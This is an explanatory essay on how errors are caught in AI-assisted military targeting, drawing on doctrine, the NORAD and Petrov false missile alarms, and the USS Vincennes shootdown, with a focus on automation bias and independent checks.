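# Catching and correcting errors in AI-assisted military targeting, and whether oversight keeps pace with operations

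## How a target is approved, and where a mistake can be caught

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and assess the result. Staffs once did most of this by hand, using photographs, intercepted signals and informants' reports. Many forces now use software for part of the work, including artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out possible targets in sensor data, combines reports about them and ranks them. Such software, known as a decision-support system, informs or recommends a decision but does not itself release a weapon. In AI-assisted targeting, a human still formally approves the strike.

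If faster software lets a staff propose ten times as many targets a day, the staff needs far more checking capacity or much quicker checks. Otherwise, each target gets less scrutiny. Errors kill civilians and can also damage the campaign that the strikes are meant to serve. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a manual in which the Pentagon acknowledges this.

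That manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which sets out the evidence a target needs. The broader doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Both documents have newer editions, so particular deadlines may have changed, but the overall process has not. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), for a ten-day course that prepares American and allied staff for targeting duties, still covers the same six phases and main checks.

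### From database record to approved target

The targeting cycle has six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment of the results. A deliberate target, which planners know about in advance and usually keep on a list, goes through all six. An example is a warehouse where analysts believe an enemy navy stores missile parts.

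The warehouse starts as a database record with an identification number, a location and a code for its function. Under the 2016 standards, only the organisation responsible for a validated record can change it. An analyst elsewhere who learns that the navy has left and a clinic has moved in must file a change request and wait for a review. The rule prevents careless edits, but it also leaves a wrong entry in place until the responsible organisation acts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that routine intelligence production may slow or stop during a crisis, which is when planners are likely to need the records most.

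Analysts working for the military command then build an electronic target folder. It describes the warehouse and its value to the enemy, names the parts whose loss would stop it working, notes protected places nearby and cites the underlying intelligence. The command must have someone review the folder before it goes further. The reviewer can catch a missing source or a vague description of the building's function, but will probably pass a complete, well-sourced folder even if its information is five years out of date.

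Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind the folder is accurate. The command sends the folder to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. Each compares the description with its own intelligence, then votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no supporting intelligence on the target must abstain and say so. The standards include a sample folder for an invented target, on which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur and the National Security Agency abstains. The imagery agency also concurs, but comments that an "unidentified area" on the map is a recreation area and should be listed as a collateral damage concern. Vetting can catch errors of that sort, but it is much less likely to catch a change that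 no agency has looked for.

Vetting is also optional. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being misdescribed or of having both civilian and military uses, because they say vetting every target would overload the agencies. In 2016, they allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it. Even a vote to disagree does not stop a strike, since the commander uses the votes to judge risk and keeps the authority to attack.

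Agencies are sent only about 20 targets a session because they must respond by a deadline, normally within ten working days. A command with an urgent operational reason can demand answers within 48 hours or sooner. At 20 a session, a list of 1,000 targets would fill 50 sessions, which would take 500 working days, or about two years, if they ran one after another at the routine pace. The real delay would be shorter because sessions can overlap and commands can justify larger batches, but the procedure is suited to hundreds of targets, not thousands in a week.

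Validation, by contrast, is compulsory. After a legal adviser makes a recommendation, the joint force commander, or a general or admiral delegated the task, confirms that the target serves the campaign's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use violence). This process takes place when the target joins a list for planning and again before it joins the list for attack. The lawyer can object that the folder describes a civilian building or that a restriction applies, but has no means of knowing about the clinic if the folder says "missile parts".

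Staff must also avoid the places on the no-strike list, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, which the force may not attack unless they lose protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) includes procedures for approving the list, distributing it and changing an entry's status. Checking a target against the list will reveal the clinic only if someone has listed it with a matching location. A listed site can also lose protection, as when troops turn a hospital into a barracks. In a reservation to the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, one member state insisted that a civilian facility in military use is by definition a military objective, and that an object with no military purpose or use cannot count as "dual use". On that reading, staff who are wrong about how a building is used will also be wrong about whether they may attack it.

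Trained and certified staff normally prepare the collateral damage estimate next, predicting the harm to people and property around the target for each weapon under consideration. In the sample folder, the estimate is 13 casualties by day and 20 by night. If the predicted harm exceeds the regional command's limits, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. The estimate can lead planners to choose a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different hour, but it does little to test whether the target has been correctly identified. If the folder describes the clinic as a warehouse, the analyst will leave the patients out of the casualty count. The method may also systematically underestimate civilian casualties, and the trade publication Defense Daily quoted an argument for recalibrating the process if it does.

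The joint force commander then approves a prioritised list. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if much time has passed since validation. Each joint force sets its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind a listed target. Once the intelligence exceeds that limit, the command must notify the validating officer that the target's validity has expired, and a target that drops off the list for this reason should go through vetting and validation again. Before then, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for new vetting only when analysts have observed a significant change in the target's function, so a change they miss does not trigger new vetting until the limit runs out.

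### The strike and the assessments after it

Several people check the warehouse again before a weapon reaches it. The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) requires intelligence staff at the flying unit to validate the location data, check that the weapon suits the target and send any change of weapon back to the officer with authority over the attack. These are good checks on wrong coordinates and unsuitable bombs, but they come late and mainly cover how to hit the building.

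Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers go over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. The reviewers confirm that the targets are legitimate and can send anything odd for closer analysis by image-comparison software. This check can fail when reviewers see only a current image, with no older one beside it, because they have little reason to doubt an outdated description. On Albergotti's account, this is roughly how planners missed the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026.

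The first assessment after a strike covers the physical result. Unit staff can review the weapon's video to confirm the impact and estimate the damage. Later stages examine whether the target still functions and whether to attack again. This battle damage assessment catches a miss or a dud. But if the target folder misidentifies a clinic as a military site, a direct hit will look like a success, because the assessors measure the result against the folder. The assessors may also have helped prepare that folder. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst*, a Pentagon job description, assigns building target folders, presenting them for vetting and writing damage reports to a single role.

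Doctrine also provides for an assessment of collateral damage, and a command may carry out a civilian-harm assessment, a review of whether a strike killed or injured civilians, and why. Unlike every earlier check, this review can start with a report of dead or injured people and work back to the target, so reviewers can discover that the target folder was wrong from the beginning. The finding comes too late for the people in the clinic, and it can make later strikes more accurate only if somebody uses it to correct the database.

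### When the target is dynamic

A dynamic target is one that a force finds or confirms during operations, with minutes or hours to decide. It may be new, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel, or an already listed target that unexpectedly becomes worth attacking. Doctrine associates dynamic targeting with the current 24-hour period of operations and divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This shorter sequence, commonly called the kill chain, runs inside the mission phase of the larger cycle.

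A sensor first detects something of possible interest. In the "fix" step, operators aim more sensors at it to identify it, locate it precisely and estimate how long it will stay exposed. They then track it. The "target" step covers validation, legal compliance, the no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate and the choice of weapon, and ends with approval. The crew or unit then engages the target, someone confirms the impact, and a fuller assessment follows.

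Most of the checks used in deliberate targeting still nominally apply to dynamic targets, but fewer people and sources are involved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of diligence, while accepting that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. Even the expedited 48-hour vetting deadline is longer than the 24-hour period, so a vote by the four agencies will seldom be practical for an unexpected target. Staff can run the six steps in parallel, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete them all by itself, with a much shorter approval process. In that case, the initial suspicion, the confirmation and the first report of the result all come from the same sensors.

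For a small class of time-sensitive targets, the joint force commander knowingly accepts more risk in exchange for speed, and settles as many decisions as possible in advance. One argument for this is that delay also has victims. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air campaign over Afghanistan in 2001, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that every early bomb needed a four-star general's approval, and that the restrictions made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula asked how many people had died as a result. Nobody can answer that precisely, and people who die because of a delay do not appear in a review of the strikes that went ahead. It is hard to establish from public documents how many minutes crews and staffs typically get, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service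 Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

### Where AI enters

In the "find" and "fix" steps, object-detection software marks shapes in an image that resemble launchers, vehicles or buildings of a certain type. Data-fusion software then combines an image, a radio signal and an informant's report into one entry on a map. It can mistakenly merge reports about two different trucks into one entry, or show one report as two because it arrived by two routes.

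Ranking affects which targets people look at first and which get little attention. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, work mostly on text. They search and summarise documents and can draft the descriptions that go into a target folder. A summary may leave out a crucial sentence or include a claim with no basis in the source, and still read smoothly.

American forces perform several of these functions with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Albergotti, Maven cuts hours or days of strike planning to minutes, can suggest targets and ways of hitting them, and takes in document summaries from models such as Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti's sources, mostly unnamed, say AI is used mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less to re-examine fixed sites already on a list. If they are right, the software mostly speeds up the part of targeting that already had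 the least time for checks, and does little to help check old records.

That is a choice about where to apply the tools. The image-comparison software that reviewers can use before a strike is also AI, and it could be run routinely on every listed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine raises the prospect that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate. Whether it would do so depends a good deal on which sources the software uses. A program that searches new images and public business listings might find the clinic, but one that summarises the existing folder will repeat that the building is a warehouse.

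### Six origins of error

Errors in targeting have different origins, and a check that works well against one may be useless against another.

| Origin | What happens | Where someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The navy left the warehouse and a clinic moved in | Comparison of old and new images; search of public records |
| Misclassification | An analyst or a program labels a water tanker as a missile launcher | Vetting by an agency with its own reporting |
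| Mistaken identity | A crew looking for one man's car follows another of the same model | A second sensor or source before the strike |
| Loss of information between systems | One office knows about the clinic, but planners use a database that omits it | Comparison of the databases |
| Uncritical human acceptance | A reviewer approves a recommendation without opening the evidence | A rule that reviewers cite the evidence; audits of approvals |
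| Execution | Someone enters a wrong coordinate, or the bomb lands next door | The flying unit's checks; weapon video afterwards |

Misclassification and mistaken identity are easy to confuse. The tanker's operators misclassify what they are looking at, because they are wrong about what kind of object it is. The crew following the car knows that it is a car but is wrong about whose it is, which is mistaken identity.

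Some rules in the 2016 standards exist because information gets lost between systems. A facility may occasionally have two identification numbers, and the responsible office should then delete the less accurate one and merge the reporting. Database coordinates are labelled "for reference only", and analysts must derive new ones if the recorded point is more than a nautical mile from the centre of the facility or falls outside it.

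Uncritical acceptance of a recommendation usually lets someone else's mistake through rather than causing the first one. When the recommendation comes from software, psychologists call this tendency to accept the machine's output and overlook evidence against it automation bias. Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned Albergotti about people relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

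### Time to check, and something to check against

Decision time runs from the first report or nomination of a target to the decision to act. Checking time is the part of that period available for testing whether the information is right, and it can be much shorter. If analysts nominate a warehouse in 2019 and a commander orders the strike in 2026, the decision time is seven years, but all the checks together may have taken a few days, most of them in 2019.

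The average time available to check a target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. In a hypothetical case, 20 reviewers on ten-hour shifts have two hours for each of 100 targets, but only 12 minutes for each of 1,000. A rise in operational tempo, the rate at which a force plans and carries out operations, therefore reduces the time available to check each target even if no commander decides to check less.

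Correction time is the time between an error and the change that stops it recurring. The dates of detection and public acknowledgement should be recorded separately. Suppose the strike on the clinic happens on 1 March. The command recognises the mistake on 3 March, admits it publicly in May and starts checking its target list against a register of clinics on 1 September. Detection takes two days and correction takes six months, during which other outdated records could lead to more strikes.

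More checking time helps only if reviewers have something to check against. An independent check uses a different source from the one that produced the claim, so that one fault cannot affect both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the command's own review of a new folder as independent. It is independent in the sense that authors should not simply approve their own work, but the reviewer still reads the author's folder. This kind of review can expose a contradiction. In the sample folder, for instance, one entry puts a mosque 432 feet northwest of the target and another puts it 432 feet to the south-southwest. A careful reader will notice the conflict, but needs a map or an image to find out which entry, if either, is right.

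When a folder is consistent but wrong, having more people read it catches almost no errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 folders rest on stale records. Three more officers could read and sign every folder without catching any of the 20. An analyst who compares each site with a recent image, and recognises three in four of the stale cases, would reduce the number to five. Checks by two agencies may be only partly independent, because both may rely on the same informant without knowing it. The rule that an agency without its own intelligence must abstain helps partly, because it prevents an uninformed vote from being counted as confirmation.

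Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. When NATO (2016) put similar wording on precautions into its targeting doctrine, the United States entered a reservation, arguing that the obligation to minimise collateral damage comes from the principle of proportionality, not distinction. The dispute is more about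 the duty's source than its existence. "Feasible" is generally taken to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances, so a staff with two days and access to a satellite must do more to verify a target than a crew with four minutes.

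## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Officers at missile-warning posts in the late Cold War sometimes had only a few minutes to decide whether a computer's report of a nuclear attack was true. The software was not AI in today's sense, but much like targeting staff now, the officers had to judge a machine's output quickly and with incomplete evidence. American investigators reconstructed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute, so their accounts show how long the checks took.

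### Two kinds of sensor

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, gathered warning data at an underground post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It sent its analysis to three American command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

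Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the alarms, explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the system relied on two physically different kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. A heat source on the ground might set off a satellite warning, but the radars would then find no missile. The satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts, so SAC's staff could compare NORAD's analysis with data that had never passed through NORAD's computers. The radars facing the Soviet Union's land-based missiles reported only to NORAD.

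A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. On 3 October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a launch off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski that the warning call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

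Staff checked a warning by telephone conference. Duty officers at the four posts first held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preparations to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

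### 9 November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. A simulated attack had entered the live warning computer, which automatically sent it to the other command posts.

NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

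*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) summarised for Brzezinski a secret memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the timings of the 1979 false warning. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct sensor data did not match the display. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. The conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a figure of eight minutes, with test data running for three of them. The two figures may have different end points, as the longer one runs until NORAD itself assessed that there was no attack.

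Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went to a heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown is probably right, because he was writing privately to the president within two weeks of the event, and after a false warning the following year he readily reported that bomber crews had started their engines.

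The popular explanation for the 1979 warning, which Wright and UPI (2019) repeat, is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software for testing NORAD's computers was simulating an attack when the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

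### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next fault appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anyone took action, and NORAD began an investigation. On 3 June false numbers appeared again and kept changing. The times below are counted from the first false display, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. They come from Brown's Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980) and Budura's NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

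| Minute | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which sees no launches |
| 2 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| About 4 | SAC's screen clears | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 14 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 land-based missiles that have already hit | Pentagon opens a display conference |
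| 15 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | | Pentagon opens a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32 | | Conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, Brown (1980) wrote that the right people had recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater learned in interviews that those people could tell because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

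The incident then lasted another half-hour, which is harder to explain. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That explanation seems generous, since NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes earlier and the new conference set off more preparations for war. The Pacific command post stayed in the air for several hours. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed to the Pentagon, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off before a watch officer held it back.

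Brzezinski's part is less certain. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, recalled Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. call from Odom about an attack by some 250 missiles, followed by a second call that raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates the calls to the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the hour matches, and 2,020 land-based missiles and 200 from submarines add up to roughly 2,200. If the story is accurate, the doubts that duty officers had within three minutes took much longer to reach the White House.

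NORAD traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared its outgoing messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles. NORAD could therefore tell SAC that nothing was coming, but its staff could not see the false warnings their equipment was sending.

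The chip may not explain all the false counts, because neither the 9,000 missiles of 28 May nor the 6 that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June can be written with only zeros and twos. Engineers from the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had caused the errors, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again.

After 3 June, NORAD installed software meant to stop the false messages, then returned its computers to the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred, and the new software didn't stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and two minutes later bomber crews were again starting their engines. After about three and a half minutes, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the warning. The display conference ended half a minute later, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.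 The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, confirms that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

### The repairs

After the false alarm in November 1979, NORAD first barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned in advance. The lasting fix was a separate building where programmers could test software away from the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, put the building's cost at $16 million. The facility began work on 29 September 1980, nearly eleven months after the false alarm, and NORAD expected it to be fully operational in March 1981.

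Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but were refused the money. After the alarm, officials approved a separate test facility in under two months. Hart and Goldwater said such approval would normally take 12 to 18. In March 1980, before the facility was built, a simulated target at a new radar site registered as a real one. NORAD called a display conference a minute after the simulation started, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

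The 1979 repairs did not prevent the June alarms because they kept test data out of the computer that analysed warnings, whereas the faulty chip was in the equipment that sent out the results. Even a finished test facility would not have prevented the 3 June alarm. Comparing each outgoing message with the sensor data would probably have caught the false warnings from both faults before they reached SAC. Checking only that each message matched the computer's output would have missed the 1979 fault.

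NORAD stopped using the faulty device on 6 June, nine days after the first brief failure, and switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. By October it had changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added software to trace each message through its preparation, and given its staff a display showing what the other posts were receiving. SAC duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under SAC's new rules, they had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

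These were good repairs. The six-second display on 28 May was an early sign of the same fault, which shows the value of investigating minor failures. But the repairs could only address known faults, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The best-known false alarm of the period occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a ground station for Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The computer reported a launch and then several more, usually said to be five in total. Petrov later said that he refused to pass the alert on as genuine because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

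Petrov had less evidence to work with than the Americans. Soviet ground radars could provide separate evidence only once a missile had climbed above their horizon, several minutes after launch. The radars eventually detected no missiles, but by his own account Petrov had already made his decision by then, mainly by comparing the warning with what he expected a real attack to look like. As far as is publicly known, Soviet forces did not go on alert.

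Most of what people know about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and there is no published log like Budura's to check them against. His exact decision time and the date engineers corrected the fault are therefore uncertain.

If Petrov had reported a real attack, it might not have led to war, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could still have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. But they might have been inclined to believe him. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet political, military and intelligence figures feared a Western first strike in 1983. Petrov's judgement probably mattered a good deal that night, though it is too much to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

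### How much of the credit belongs to people

In the American cases, officers could overrule the display quickly because they also had separate sensor data. Brown attributed the safe outcomes to "human safeguards", and Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that people had correctly overruled the machine, but these explanations give people too much of the credit. In June 1980, officers might have managed without the separate data because the numbers on the display made so little sense. The simulated attack of 1979 was designed to look real, and an officer with only NORAD's display would have had much less reason to doubt it. A reviewer who sees only a target folder is in a similar position.

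Practice also helped. The four posts held 2,159 routine display conferences in the first half of 1980, about 12 a day, so duty officers were used to calling one another about odd readings. But rehearsed procedure also led SAC to send its crews to their aircraft on 6 June, even though the same computers had falsely indicated an attack three days earlier.

Brown accepted that because SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to ready them at any warning, however unlikely, or risk losing them on the ground. Starting engines is easy to reverse and gives commanders a little longer to check the warning before they do anything irreversible. But the other side may notice. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader,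 Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Officers were also lucky that the separate sensors detected no launches when the chip failed. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as an exercise. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, officers comparing the display with the sensors would have seen real launches on both. The political scientist Scott Sagan has made this argument about the alarms generally, adding that officers might also have reacted more strongly during a crisis.

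The record is too small and too selective to show that people reliably catch such errors. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, all of which ended safely. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). The real risk was surely far lower, because several more decisions stood between a conference and a launch, but four cases are too few to estimate how low. The record also suffers from survivorship bias. If one of the alarms had ended in nuclear war, the archives and most historians might not have survived, so the alarms that people can study today are the ones that ended well, whether the checks were good or bad.

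The smaller failures are poorly documented too. NORAD's staff told the senators that its equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

The record also contains no real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time, so these cases cannot show how often the same people would have missed a real attack. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Missile-warning staff had good reason to expect that a report of a mass attack was wrong. Targeting staff usually expect a target folder to be right, because most of the folders they see have already passed several reviews, so a wrong one can get through more easily.

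## Aircraft shot down in error: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

The officers who judged missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 could not launch anything themselves, so other people could still catch a mistake before it led to war. Air-defence crews can fire within seconds of deciding to, and if the threat is real, waiting may get them killed. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's computers, took an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down. In March and April 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after their computers misclassified the jets as missiles and the crews trusted the classification.

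### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. In May 1987 an Iraqi attack had mistakenly hit another American warship, the Stark, and captains had since received clearer orders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force shared the airport with airlines and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

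The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system with a long-range radar and computers that can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could measure an aircraft's position, height and speed, but not its type. To identify the type, the crew relied partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transmitter sends a coded signal and a device on the aircraft replies automatically. Civil and military aircraft both send "Mode III" replies, but only military aircraft send "Mode II".

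Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The times below are in Iranian local time and come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | Crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
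| 10:19 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still Mode III only | Identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire; warnings continue |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending |
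| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Captain orders the launch |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board. It had climbed steadily since take-off and stayed inside its assigned air corridor, about three miles from the centre line.

### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His set accepted replies only from within a set area, called a range gate, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the gate was still over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and atmospheric conditions that day could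 have carried the signal unusually far.

The main Aegis computers never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. But the supervisor announced over the ship's internal voice net what he had seen, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched. After that, the supervisor's misreading looked like output from the system.

The airliner's track number caused more confusion. Aegis first assigned it 4474, then changed the number to 4131, apparently because another ship had reported the same aircraft as 4131. Soon afterwards, 4474 belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away. Some later analysts think that someone who wanted to know what the airliner was doing asked about 4474 and was correctly told what the other aircraft was doing. Fogarty's team ruled out one version of this theory, finding that no two aircraft had shared the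 number 4131 on the data link between ships.

That does not rule out a mix-up over 4474. The investigators' timeline shows that an operator called up the old number for five seconds at 10:22, when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported that the airliner had been flying at 445 knots, although Aegis showed about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up but may be a coincidence. The tapes could not settle the question because they did not record what the captain, Will Rogers, and his closest advisers had selected on their consoles.

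The investigators put more weight on stress. A petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He used every gap on the voice net to call out its range and height, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously bends new data to fit. The investigators also considered simpler explanations. His listeners may have mistaken the shrinking range he read out for height, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself.

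Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that view independently. Some of their memories were certainly wrong. One remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet before the launch, but the airliner did not reach that altitude until 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

The large screens could not show altitude, but each operator had a small readout that did. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had one directly in front of him. This officer told the investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable.

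Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. He was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to keep the other pointing at the boats that books and equipment fell off the desks. The lack of time explains a good deal, but it doesn't explain why nobody near him read the altitude, which would have taken a second or two.

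### Whether the altitude would have mattered

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, arguing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept treating it as an unidentified aircraft that was assumed hostile.

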